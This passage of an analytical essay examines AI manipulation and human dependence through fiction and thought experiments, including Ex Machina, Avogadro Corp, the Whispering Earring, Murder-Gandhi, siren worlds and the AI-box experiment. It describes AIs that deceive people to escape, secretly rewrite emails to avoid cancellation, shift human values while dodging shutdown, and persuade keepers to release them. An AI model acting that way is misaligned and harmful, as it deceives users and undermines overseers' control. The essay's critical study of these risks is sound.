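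Removing the AI's interest in the answer would probably help more. An AI that met its goal equally well whether Lars uploaded or stayed would have no reason to empty his city or buy him a drink. Hanna gave CelestAI a goal that made every refusal a loss, and her rule left CelestAI to deal with those who refused.

The rule still has some force. The last man on Earth never agrees to be uploaded, and CelestAI doesn't upload him, but he has to live alone to keep refusing. After he dies, CelestAI starts turning the planet into computers. In "Always Say No", a spin-off by another writer, Defoloce, a former soldier called Greg also keeps refusing to upload, but according to TV Tropes, CelestAI enlists him to help reach people who are now willing.

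### "Ex Machina": attachment in a week

Alex Garland's film "Ex Machina" (2014) shows a machine that controls very little of its target's world. Caleb Smith, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a staff lottery to spend a week at the remote house of the company's founder, Nathan Bateman. Bateman asks him to talk to Ava, a humanoid robot behind glass, and judge whether she has a mind.

Ava and Caleb meet in a series of short sessions. She asks about his life and can tell from his face when he is lying. During a power cut, when the cameras stop recording, she tells him not to trust Nathan, which gives them a secret. She later tells him that she causes the power cuts. She puts on a dress and a wig and talks about going on a date with him. When Caleb learns that Nathan plans to replace her and wipe her memories, he decides to help her escape and changes the security system so that a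 power cut will unlock the doors. Ava gets out and leaves him trapped inside.

Nathan had prepared much of this before the first session. The lottery was fake, and he picked Smith for being a decent man with no family or girlfriend. Smith asks whether Nathan based Ava's face on the pornography Smith had looked at, and Nathan nearly admits it. The real test was whether Ava could use Smith to escape. A researcher who studied only transcripts of the sessions would miss the choice of target and face, which may have mattered more than anything Ava said.

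Smith is also partly right. Nathan lies to him, and Ava is a prisoner and in danger. Those are good reasons to help her, and someone with no romantic interest might have done the same. But he is wrong to believe that she cares about him and that they will leave together. Nathan suggests that she may only be pretending to like him, but by then Smith has good reason to discount anything Nathan says. Smith has already changed the locks by the time Nathan explains the whole test.

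### "Avogadro Corp": a silent editor

In William Hertling's novel "Avogadro Corp" (2011), the machine uses relationships that people already have instead of building its own. David Ryan leads the team developing ELOPe at a large internet company. ELOPe is a program that rewrites an e-mail so that the recipient is more likely to do what the sender asks. It studies the recipient's past correspondence to find wording that has worked on them. The program uses so much computing power that the company may cancel it, so Ryan secretly instructs it to protect its own project and lets it alter messages without showing the senders.

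Requests that help the project then start to succeed. A manager who approves new servers sees a sensible message from a colleague and does not know that software has changed it. Each approval makes ELOPe more capable and harder to remove. These small steps add up across different people, none of whom has to change their beliefs very much.

This is a particularly simple form of hidden influence. Unlike Ana, who knows that her assistant is advising her, Hertling's managers don't know that a third party has entered the conversation. The sender and the recipient could easily discover the tampering by comparing their copies of the message or talking on the phone, so the method depends on people trusting e-mail enough not to check.

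### "The Player of Games": good aims and a false choice

Iain M. Banks's novel "The Player of Games" (1988) is set partly in the Culture, a rich and peaceful society where superintelligent computers called Minds run most things. Jernau Morat Gurgeh, one of its best game players, is famous and bored. He hesitates when Contact, the organization that deals with other civilizations, suggests a voyage of about five years to the Empire of Azad, where a very complex game decides people's rank and who becomes emperor.

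A small robot, or drone, called Mawhrin-Skel then tempts him into cheating in a match. It records him and threatens to publish the recording unless he helps it rejoin Special Circumstances, Contact's covert branch, which had rejected it. He can best gain influence with Contact by doing what it wants, so he agrees to go.

In Azad another drone, Flere-Imsaho, accompanies Gurgeh. When he is losing an important match, it takes him through the poor parts of the capital and shows him the broadcasts of torture that the ruling class watches for pleasure. He goes back angry and wins. He eventually outplays the emperor, and the Empire collapses. Flere-Imsaho tells him that the Culture had wanted this from the beginning. Banks reveals on the last page that Flere-Imsaho and Mawhrin-Skel are the same drone, which Gurgeh never finds out.

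Gurgeh knows that someone is blackmailing him and believes that Contact is offering him a way out, but the threat and the offer come from the same people. He can take the blackmail into account when he decides what to do, but he doesn't know that his blackmailer and his recruiter share an aim. He did choose to cheat, which makes him less innocent than Lars, though the Minds had studied him so closely that he may have had little chance of turning the drone down.

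The Minds have a much better excuse than Nathan or Ryan. Azad is a cruel empire, and a player who knew he was there to destroy it might have played badly or given the plan away. As with Asimov's Machines, the secrecy that makes the plan work also keeps anyone from judging it in time. Gurgeh was bored enough that he might have agreed to an honest request, but because the Minds arranged the blackmail, nobody will ever know whether he would have. Unlike CelestAI, which left Lars no home to return to, the Minds left Gurgeh one, and he returns to it.

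The four machines differ most in how much of the target's world they control.

| Story | Goal | Information held | Lever | Time taken | What the target notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendship is Optimal" (Lars) | Upload everyone | Deep knowledge of human psychology, and of Lars's love of money and status | Other people's departure, alcohol, a bad first month | Probably a year or more | Nearly everything, but too late |
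| "Ex Machina" | Escape | Smith's face and answers, and a body based on Nathan's profile of him | Affection, shared secrets, real danger | One week | The flirting, but not what it is for |
| "Avogadro Corp" | Keep the project alive | Years of e-mail | Wording, under a colleague's name | Weeks | Ordinary, reasonable requests |
| "The Player of Games" | Bring down an empire | Gurgeh's play, character and boredom | Blackmail with a convenient way out, later anger | About five years | The blackmail, but not who is behind it |

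### Who writes the victim's reply

Like Asimov, Iceman writes both the machine's prediction and the person's response. He has CelestAI expect Lars to ask for a new brain after a bad month, and then he has Lars ask. The scene can feel like a demonstration of CelestAI's skill because the prediction comes true.

Readers tend to like this effect. Steven_Bukal, who commented on a draft, praised the way people leave a conversation with CelestAI in the state of mind it wants them in. He suggested strengthening this by having CelestAI tailor its approach more closely to each person, perhaps even contradicting itself from one person to the next. This is good advice for a writer, but making the story more convincing would not make it better evidence.

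He also expected some readers to wonder why Lars, or anybody else, never tries to shut CelestAI down. He had assumed that it made itself invincible before doing anything that would antagonize people. If so, its gentle methods depend on overwhelming force. It can annoy Lars, wait for months and try again because nobody can switch it off, whereas an assistant whose owner can cancel the subscription has much less room for error.

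Iceman also takes the machine itself as given. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the site that hosts the story, argues that nobody has built anything like CelestAI, because GPT and AlphaGo do not have a single formal goal that they extrapolate in ways people would object to. The post also denies that any system of the time was an agent in the sense the story needs, a claim that depends more on when it was made. Neither point rules out a machine like Hertling's ELOPe, which does its damage with a crude instruction and access to email.

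Plots also hide how quickly a chain of uncertain steps becomes unreliable. If a plan needs 20 steps to work and each independently has a 90% chance, the whole plan succeeds about 12% of the time. A writer has to show only the run in which every step works, and a reader who finds each scene plausible may find the whole plot plausible too.

The calculation is less reassuring if the machine can try again. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance, the chance of success per step rises to 99%, and the plan succeeds about 82% of the time. Much therefore depends on whether a failed attempt makes the target wary. Ava has one week and one visitor, and she would probably have had no second chance with Smith if he had told Nathan about her first secret warning. CelestAI can fail to persuade Lars one day and return the next with a different argument. Only Banks shows much of this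 recovery from failure, when Gurgeh starts to lose and the drone has to take him into the city to make him angry.

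## The Whispering Earring and advice that is always right

CelestAI, Ava, ELOPe and the Culture's Minds all want something their targets might refuse. A person could also lose control of her life to an adviser that wants nothing for itself. Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) describes such an adviser in a short parable that readers call "The Whispering Earring".

The earring is a small piece of topaz on a gold wire, kept in the treasure vaults of an imaginary city, Til Iosophrang. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If she keeps it on, it never makes that suggestion again. From then on it advises her on her decisions, always in the form "Better for you if you...", and it is always right. Its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, though it is not always the best possible and won't necessarily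 make her a king. It aims only at what will make her happiest, even if that means telling her to do her job badly and go home to bed.

At first the earring advises its wearer only on major decisions. As it gets to know her, it also tells her when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast, and the breakfast turns out to be exactly what she wanted. Later it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, which stand for single muscle movements, such as tightening the biceps by about 35%. With practice, her muscles learn to respond by reflex. This is the last change, and she usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. A book of the histories of 274 wearers records nobody who regretted following the advice, and everyone in it who ignored the advice regretted doing so.

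A man called Kadmi Rachumion investigates the earring and confirms from records and living wearers that its first suggestion is always to take it off. The priests who prepare the dead for burial eventually admit to him that the wearers' brains were deformed. The neocortex, the outer layer that people need for planning and reasoning, had wasted away, and the parts that handle reflexes had grown huge. Kadmi then pierces his own ear, talks with the earring for two hours, takes it off, and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the vaults. Alexander doesn't reveal what it told him.

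Alexander never calls the earring an AI. In a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a reader quoted his later explanation that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". On that reading, someone who always knew the best choice would have nothing left to choose, so people need some foolishness for their freedom to be of any use. Another reader objected that a person who made such good decisions with her own brain would be working it hard, so it would not waste away. That seems right, and it explains why so many readers took the parable to be about a device. By 2025, some were applying it to chatbots and coding assistants. *A Market of Whispering Earrings*, a post on LessWrong, uses it to ask what people should hand over to a private AI and what they should keep under their own control.

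### Whether good advice can manipulate

For most of the story, the wearer knows that the earring is influencing her and why. It tells her nothing false, so it doesn't manipulate her under Noggle's 1996 account. The hidden-influence account is also hard to apply, since she hears every word. But she doesn't know what the earring does to its wearers' brains, because the priests have kept quiet about it. If manipulation only requires that she lacks full understanding, as in Bengio and colleagues' definition, this ignorance may be enough.

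The advice is not rational persuasion either. The earring gives no reasons for its verdicts, so she can judge it only by its record. Trusting a source with a perfect record is reasonable, and people trust a good doctor who is in a hurry in the same way. Klenk defines manipulation as influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons, which would probably cover the earring from its first advice about breakfast, and perhaps the hurried doctor too. The hisses and clicks are a clearer case, because they bypass her judgement completely. But she reached that stage by following advice she had good reason to follow, from a device whose only aim was her happiness.

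The earring's defenders rely heavily on its warning. One of them, in a 2026 post on LessWrong, compared it to informed consent and pointed out that a device clever enough to run someone's life could have lied. The warning is good evidence against malice, but it is a poor way of getting consent because it doesn't mention the earring's effect on the brain. If a surgeon told a patient that she would be better off without an operation, but not that it would destroy most of her cortex, her consent to it would not be informed.

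The warning also comes too early, before the wearer has any reason to believe the earring. After a year of perfect advice she would have good reason to believe it, but by then it no longer gives the warning. She could still realize that the warning was right, since living wearers remember that first suggestion well enough to tell Kadmi about it, but they keep the earring on.

According to the records, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it, yet all 274 wearers must have disobeyed its first suggestion, which was to take it off. Either they regretted keeping it on, and their lives were less happy than they looked, or the book leaves out their most important act of disobedience.

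The absence of other regrets doesn't prove much either. Once the earring controls single muscles, it also controls what the wearer says, even telling her to "Articulate the letter p". Any report that she is satisfied then comes from the device that Kadmi is investigating, much as Lars approved of his new brain after CelestAI had altered it. The corpses are better evidence because they don't depend on anything the earring made the wearers say.

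### Dependence without a hostile aim

Whether or not this is manipulation, the wearer may lose her skill at making decisions, the authorship of her life, or her existence as a person. These losses are separate, so an argument that she has suffered one may not apply to the others.

The loss of skill is the easiest to explain. The wearer works out what to do, compares it with the earring's advice, and finds the advice better. After this happens often enough, working out her own answer seems like wasted effort, and she stops. Without practice her judgement gets worse, which makes it even more sensible to ask next time. The result is dependence, a state in which a person can no longer decide well, or no longer tries to, without the system's advice. Dependence can develop even if nobody wants it to. The company behind Ana's assistant earned more when she relied on it, but the earring gains nothing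 from the wearer's reliance.

Alexander promises only that the advice will be better than the wearer's own ideas, and that standard gets easier to meet as her judgement declines. Suppose she would at first get six decisions in ten right by herself, and the earring gets eight. If after years of disuse her judgement would get only two right, advice that got three right would still be better than her own. In the parable the wearers' lives stay excellent, so the earring's advice evidently doesn't get worse. But a company that compared its assistant's advice with what users would now do unaided could find the assistant's lead growing just because the users were getting worse. One of Alexander's first readers asked the better question of whether the wearer's judgement would have grown if she had never worn the earring.

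The lost skill matters less if the adviser stays available and stays right. Many people have forgotten how to do long division, which rarely hurts them because calculators are everywhere. The earring never fails, so a wearer who keeps it loses little by being unable to decide without it. Someone who depends on a commercial assistant is more vulnerable, because the company can change it, raise the price or shut it down.

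The 2026 dispute on LessWrong began with someone who had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as a diary and organizer for a couple of months. The writer was getting through tasks put off for years and keeping up new habits, and no longer wanted to play video games for eight hours a day. They read the parable as a warning about giving up one's agency in return for results, and wondered whether Claude was working like training wheels or whether agency is more like a muscle that needs use. The writer also usually has a burst of energy in spring, so even the improvement may not have come from using Claude. Putting the chatbot away for a month would help to answer the question for this one person, but finding out how many people defer to chatbots requires usage data.

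### Whose decisions they are

Even if the wearer could take the earring off at any time and decide as well as ever, she might still complain that the decisions she made while wearing it were not her own. A reader in the Hacker News discussion compared wearing the earring to doing a crossword while a voice whispers the letter for each square. Anyone can look up the answers to a crossword, but people want to solve it themselves.

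Another reader replied that the earring would stay silent if solving the crossword was what she wanted. This is a good reply, since an adviser that cares about her happiness should notice when she enjoys deciding for herself. But it also suggests a reason for the first warning. Some people want to run their own lives the way others want to solve their own crosswords, and the best advice for them would be to take the earring off.

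The 2026 commenters used chess as a similar example. If Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, copied the moves of the chess program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. The earring's defender answered that people who enjoy chess can play it, and people who only want to win can use the program. Both sides are right about chess, but they disagree about how much of life resembles it. Booking a flight doesn't, because hardly anyone minds who finds the cheapest fare, but marriage probably does. If a couple learned that a device had picked every kind word the wife had said to her husband for twenty years, he might feel that he had married the device, and she might feel that she had missed her own marriage.

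The earring also has to decide what "happiest" means. One Hacker News reader pointed out that people have conflicting wants, such as eating cake and being in shape, or watching films and writing a book. An adviser that serves only the wearer's aims must still choose which of them to serve. That choice may shape her more than all its advice about breakfast, and it could go wrong without her noticing. *The Diamond Earrings*, a short story that varies Alexander's parable, deals with willpower and the "Goodharting" of values, which means pursuing a measure of something until it no longer tracks the thing itself.

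In 2012, one reader thought the wasted brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and imagined a subtler device called "Consequence Glasses", which change how things look, sound and taste according to where they would lead. Swindlers look like swindlers, people pitching bad career moves have annoying voices, and salad tastes amazing. The wearer sets the strength with a knob from 0 to 1, then does whatever she feels like doing. It is harder to say what she has lost, because no voice tells her what to do. But it is easier to call the influence hidden, because after a few years she would probably mistake the glasses' judgement for her own taste. She did choose the setting herself, though, and can turn it back.

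### Whether the wearer survives

The earring's defender also denied that the wearer dies. After her neocortex is gone, she still runs her affairs and her family still loves her. The defender argued that something must be storing her memories and plans, and that only the earring could be doing so. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to her later self. If he was right, and the earring continues that chain, then the wearer survives on better hardware than her brain.

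In 2012, Alexander had appealed to the opposite intuition by asking a reader whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals, and go on living her life, but better. The question doesn't settle anything, because someone who accepts Parfit's view could say yes, as long as the worm also kept her memories and character.

A stronger objection is that the parable never establishes the continuity. Alexander says that wearers are successful and loved, but that could be true even if they had become quite different people. The earring needs to know what pleases a woman to make her happy, but it may not need to know much else about her. One commenter argued that a scientist who can predict an ant does not have an ant living inside him. A model of a whole human life might be detailed enough for the person to live inside it, but nothing in the parable requires the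 earring's model to be that detailed. And if the wearers' minds did move into the earring, they may have survived the deaths of their bodies, so Kadmi may have locked 274 people in a vault.

Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) describes something closer to a true copy. People carry a small computer, the jewel, that learns to reproduce what their brain does. A second device corrects the jewel wherever it differs from the brain, until surgeons can remove the brain and let the jewel take over. The narrator finds out that he is the jewel when this correction fails and his body stops doing what he wants.

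The jewel is supposed to do what its owner would have done, mistakes included, so a jewel that made better decisions would be faulty. The earring succeeds by departing from what the wearer would have done. A person could therefore accept the jewel as a way of surviving and still refuse the earring.

The defender answered that he takes stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, makes better decisions on them, and regards himself as the same man. But he approves of his medicated self even when he is off the drug, a check that a wearer without a neocortex can't make. He also pointed out that nobody consciously controls each muscle in a spoken word. But those unconscious systems mostly carry out what a person has decided to say, while the earring decides for its wearer.

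The chess example shows only that the games would not be Carlsen's if he copied the program. He would still be Carlsen, so it does not show that the wearer dies. The argument that the wearer dies depends on the wasted neocortex, and disuse does not damage a real brain nearly that much. A real assistant is therefore much more likely to deprive people of their skill or their authorship than to end their existence.

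### An adviser that is sure of itself and wrong

Unlike Alexander's earring, which is always right by stipulation, the well-meaning adviser in Stanisław Lem's earlier story "Automatthew's Friend" (1964) is wrong. A robot called Automatthew owns Wuch, a mass-produced electronic companion that supplies sensible advice, warnings and encouragement. *Etyka robotów w Bajkach… Stanisława Lema* (Mazur-Lejman, 2017), a Polish article on the ethics of Lem's robots, retells what happens when an accident strands them on a desert island.

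Wuch is indestructible and can wait forever, but it calculates that nobody will rescue Automatthew in time, so it advises him to kill himself and avoid the suffering ahead. When he resists, it praises the safety of the dead and mocks him for clinging to hope. Automatthew is so furious that he tries to destroy it. But Wuch has overlooked the ship's SOS signal, and help arrives much sooner than it predicted.

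Unlike the earring, Wuch gives reasons, and Automatthew could have asked what they left out. Mazur-Lejman doesn't think Lem rejects Wuch's general reflections on death, which she compares to those of the ancient philosopher Hegesias. The advice was wrong because of one missing fact, and Wuch sounded just as certain without it. A second adviser might have remembered the signal. Automatthew survived because he could still refuse advice he had failed to refute, whereas an earring wearer who had reached the stage of hisses and clicks would have obeyed by reflex.

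## Thought experiments about small steps and superior persuaders

The earring's wearer slowly loses the ability to refuse its advice. In another of Scott Alexander's thought experiments, a man can still refuse but stops wanting to. It appears in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), a LessWrong post about why people who take one small step sometimes can't stop there.

### Murder-Gandhi and the pills

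Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he knows people would die, and he doesn't want that. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that removes 1% of his reluctance to murder. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives. He takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

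Suppose the original Gandhi, after careful thought, would take up to five pills. That would leave him with $5 million and 95% of his pacifism, the least he needs to be sure of acting on his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original's pacifism, and to him 90% looks about as safe as 95% did to the original. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points less pacifist than himself, he never reaches a level where he wants to stop, and after 100 pills he is rampaging through Delhi with $100 million.

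Each Gandhi correctly understands how much he will be paid for the pill he is offered and how it will change him, and he accepts that change. But he compares the man he will become only with the man he is now, and soon no one is making the comparison with the original Gandhi. The original would presumably have refused the whole series if it had been offered as a package, just as Ana would have refused on the first day to trade her choir for an assistant.

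Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but Alexander finds that odd, since it means giving up a nearly free $1 million to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander instead suggests a fence at a Schelling point, a somewhat arbitrary point that people can settle on because it stands out. The term is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop at five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth.

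The 95% Gandhi would still love to draw a new line at 90%, but the oath gives him a reason not to take the sixth pill, since he would have to break his word or lose his possessions. Relying on the friend is safer than relying on the oath, because the friend isn't taking any pills.

Gandhi could do nearly as well without an oath if he could foresee his own later choices. A Gandhi with five points of reluctance left doesn't mind losing them all, so he will take every remaining pill. A Gandhi with six points stops, because one more pill would lead him to zero, a bigger loss than he accepts. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi with 12 points stops because he would otherwise fall to six, and the pattern repeats at every multiple of six up to 96. The original Gandhi, who has 100 points, can therefore take four pills, knowing that he will refuse the fifth.

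| How Gandhi decides | Pills taken | Money | Reluctance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first pill | 0 | $0 | 100% |
| Judges each pill by his values at the time | 100 | $100 million | 0% |
| Binds himself at the start to stop at five | 5 | $5 million | 95% |
| Foresees what every later Gandhi will do | 4 | $4 million | 96% |

Gandhi's foresight works only because he knows that the offers will continue and how far each later version of himself would go. Ana knew neither. When her assistant first suggested that she skip a rehearsal, she had no reason to expect a second suggestion, and anyone who wanted her to leave the choir would have wanted her not to expect one.

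### When a small step leads to more

Alexander also describes a slippery slope without pills or a buyer. He starts playing the computer game *Civilization* in the evening, planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth losing ten minutes of sleep. The same trade seems worthwhile at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. If he sets midnight as his limit early in the evening, he can later see his choice as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. Beeminder, a service that charges people when they miss their own targets, reprinted the post as *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*.

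In a third example, nobody's values change. Fifty-one small religions each have 1% of a country's population, and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists goes along with a ban on them, and later with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. The remaining legal religions now have 48% of the population, so the atheists can outvote them and ban Zoroastrianism too. The Zoroastrian wants to resist as much as ever, but he has lost the allies he needed. Lars had a similar problem, since CelestAI drew away the people who made his city worth living in before it put much effort into Lars himself.

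Alexander concludes that a slippery slope is real when a step changes people's willingness or ability to oppose the next one. Many small steps change neither. For example, parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and he thinks this exception to free speech has itself become a stable stopping point.

Murder-Gandhi also makes gradual change unusually easy for the person paying for it. Every pill pushes Gandhi in the same direction and none wears off, whereas someone who skips a rehearsal may miss the singing and go back the next week. Whether real influences add up in this way is an empirical question. Since Gandhi knows exactly what each pill will do to him, the deal isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence account. His case shows how a person can go badly wrong through a series of informed choices, and a manipulator who also hid the effects would have an easier job.

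### An AI that changes tastes in the open

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), the AI researcher Katja Grace imagines an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes on them near the letter X. She points out that it could start promoting stripes rather than hide its wish until it was strong enough to take over the world, as much writing on AI risk assumes it would. It could design a striped flag with an X on it and say that the flag stands for something people already like, or start using "Xax" as slang for anything that happens near red stripes. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could argue for its values directly, take them for granted in passing, or hint that the elite shares them.

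She thinks this would often be the better bet. Control of 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future on average, so an AI with a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking over everything would do just as well by making sure of 1%. It would also avoid the risk that its makers catch it plotting and shut it down. But an AI that announced a strange goal early would give its makers a chance to retrain it.

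If Grace is right, people would find it easier to notice these systems than ones that lie in wait. But they might also face powerful attempts to change human values well before any AI could seize control. At worst, she says, they might lose nearly everything they value this way. She isn't sure the change would be bad, though, and says she hasn't thought the idea through very far. If people enjoy talking to each other, and the symbols they use slowly come to satisfy some obscure urge of an AI's too, both sides seem to have gained. One reader replied that the outcome depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that wanted stripes on some things would leave room for everything else, but one that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes would not.

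Some of Grace's methods are more open than others. Anyone can answer a direct argument for stripes, but a hint that important people like stripes works best on those who don't ask where the hint came from. Such a hint would probably count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account.

Her case also shows a weakness in the lesson people usually draw from murder-Gandhi. People living in 1750 would have refused many of today's values if offered them as a package, yet few people today think this proves history went wrong. So a series of changes can't be condemned just because an earlier self or society would have refused the whole series. Readers know that Gandhi's final state is terrible because they already think murder is wrong. They have no such reason to object to stripes, and they would disagree among themselves about a change such as caring less about privacy. Cultural change has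 also been shaped so far by many competing people, most of whom had to live with the results, whereas a single system talking to billions of people might have much less competition.

### Adults, children and candy

Gandhi's buyer has to pay for every step, and Grace's AI has to come up with something people will like. A superior persuader might need less, because it understands people far better than they understand it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to gain control. The AI could use it to recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade governments and companies to adopt a policy.

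Bostrom says more about what this ability would be good for than how it would work. He argues that people dominate other animals because their mental faculties are slightly better, and that much better faculties would therefore bring extreme power. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, one participant doubted this inference. They argued that if people succeeded because they can store and pass on information, general intelligence may not be what matters. Another suggested that an AI with plenty of money might need only ordinary human skill at persuasion to get AI researchers to help it, in which case people could be in trouble long before any machine becomes a superhuman persuader.

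Money matters here because people often do what others want in return for something. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a post that ranks degrees of persuasive power, points out that a mediocre car salesman can at least offer a ride in a cool car, and an employer can offer a salary and a high-status job. Intelligence alone can't supply any of these. If persuasion depends mostly on such goods, a brilliant mind that can only send text may not get very far, whereas CelestAI could offer people a whole world.

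Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, made the best-known comparison at a conference in August 2025, when he warned that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy (Matt Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). In a January 2025 radio interview that Université Paris 1 (2025) summarized for students, he speculated that AI agents could gradually persuade people to hand over control of bank accounts, military systems or economic infrastructure.

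The candy comparison illustrates well a bad deal in which the child understands what she is getting but not what she is giving up, and may be delighted. It is weaker as an argument. The adult's advantage comes partly from having the candy and being in charge of the house, and even then adults often fail to get a three-year-old to go to bed. Adults can also take precautions that a small child can't, such as asking a lawyer to read a contract or waiting a week before signing it. These precautions would help less against an AI that could foresee them, but the AI would still have more to get around than an adult does with a child.

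Hinton's own proposal suggests that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. He wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, because a mother controlled by her baby is the only case he knows of where the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and longtime friend, told CNN that this was the wrong framing, and that nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. A year later, in Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), Hinton still doubted that people could keep control of such systems by outthinking them.

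### Futures selected for looking good

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has described how a secretly evil superintelligence could manipulate people just by choosing what to show them. In his thought experiment, people ask the AI to design future worlds for them to inspect, and if they approve of one, it comes about. Tight constraints force the AI to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It will look for a "siren world", one that seems irresistible and hides as much suffering as possible. It can probably find one, because a future universe is vast and complicated, while people's questions and checks are much simpler.

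Armstrong imagines how he might fall for one himself. At first the world looks complicated and wrong, but slightly intriguing. As he looks further, it confirms ideas about a good life that he had only half formed, and whenever he has a doubt, he finds more evidence that the AI understands what he values. He could study it for years, convinced that he was growing wiser. By then he would be judging the world partly by standards he had picked up from it, much as the later Gandhis judge the pills by values that the pills have altered.

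If siren worlds are possible, a thorough enough search for the world that looks best will find one even without an evil AI or anyone else planning it. Suppose that one world in a million looks acceptable, and one in a trillion is a siren world that looks better than any honest one. A search through ten trillion worlds for the most attractive will come across about ten siren worlds, so it will almost certainly end in one. Someone who takes the first acceptable world has only about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a siren world.

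Armstrong argues that a search for worlds that seem good will usually rank a world designed only to impress above one where people are happy. For example, if the judge counts smiles, a superintelligence that runs a world of puppets will score higher than one that looks after independent people. This is his reply to the objection that good worlds might be much more common than siren worlds, since it should be simpler to make people happy than to make them miserable and hide it.

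He recommends searching less hard. People could settle for a world that is good enough, or choose only among futures they could reach through real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and with the odds above, the chance that any of them is a siren world is about 1 in 30,000. That estimate fails if one of the decisions puts in charge an AI that is trying to win people's approval.

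A personal assistant could run a small version of this search every day. It might generate a thousand true remarks about Ana's week and show her the one she is most likely to act on. She could check that remark and find nothing wrong, because the manipulation would be in choosing it over the 999 others she never saw.

### How hard people are to persuade

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to show that a person's resolve never to release a superintelligence would not be enough to contain it safely. He played the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and a volunteer who was sure of refusing played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky could use any argument but could not offer anything real in return for release, and the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none. He ran the test twice that year, for $10 and $20, and both gatekeepers reported letting the AI out. He later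 said he won one of three further rounds. Neither side may reveal what was said, so nobody else can tell what worked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and a single conversation shows little about influence spread over years.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are generally much harder to fool than such stories suggest. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues from evolution that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have stopped listening and communication would have died out. It survived because people developed what he calls open vigilance. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes this as accepting new information when the argument is sound or the source trustworthy, while also checking whether the claim is plausible and the speaker credible. People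 readily change their minds about trivial matters, but much less readily about beliefs important to them.

Mercier argues that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much. In his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the host summarized his view as being that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. Mercier accepts that people believe false confessions and fall for quack medicine. According to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, he explains these failures as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. He also doubts that AI will do much to persuade whole populations of ideas that don't already appeal to them.

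Elon Musk made one of the most dramatic claims about superhuman persuasion in October 2026, when he posted that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted" by extremely persuasive superintelligences. The word comes from gaming, where it means beating an opponent with a single attack. A machine that could do this would not need to manipulate people gradually. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he gave no evidence or example.

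Mercier's argument applies less well to a patient AI adviser. Vigilance relies on cues, such as whether a claim fits what the listener already believes and whether the speaker has been right before, and an AI could learn to provide these cues. It could give Ana excellent advice about trains, taxes and recipes for three years, all of which she can check, and then use the trust it has earned to persuade her on a question she can't check. Mercier accepts that people are bad at noticing when two sources of information are really one. If the same assistant drafts the messages of three of Ana's friends, their agreement may look to her like three separate opinions. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion a natural and profitable use of AI that is easy to train for, so companies may train systems to provide these cues without meaning to deceive anyone.

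Some cues, however, are hard to fake. An AI can build a record of good advice only by giving good advice, so Ana benefits during the first three years. She can also ask who benefits when she follows its advice. The AI can try to hide the answer, but it can't change it by being clever. If she can't judge an adviser at all, she can stop listening, as people did with untrustworthy speakers long before AI.

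Mercier's evolutionary argument is less reassuring than it might seem, because human vigilance developed against other humans, who were about as clever as their listeners. Even for human persuaders, Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than scholars tend to think, but finds it far less convincing that vigilance makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful. An adviser also may not have to change any belief that matters to Ana, since she was already tired on Thursdays and the assistant only had to bring it up at the right time.

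### Whose choice it is afterwards

If an adviser like that succeeds, it's unclear whether Ana's decision to resign is still her own. The philosopher Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), deals with a related question, whether people can deserve blame for choices that other causes have fixed.

In all four cases, Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. He isn't acting under compulsion, he approves of his own motives, and he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning directly through a radio-like link to his brain. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary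 upbringing, but he lives in a universe where past events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

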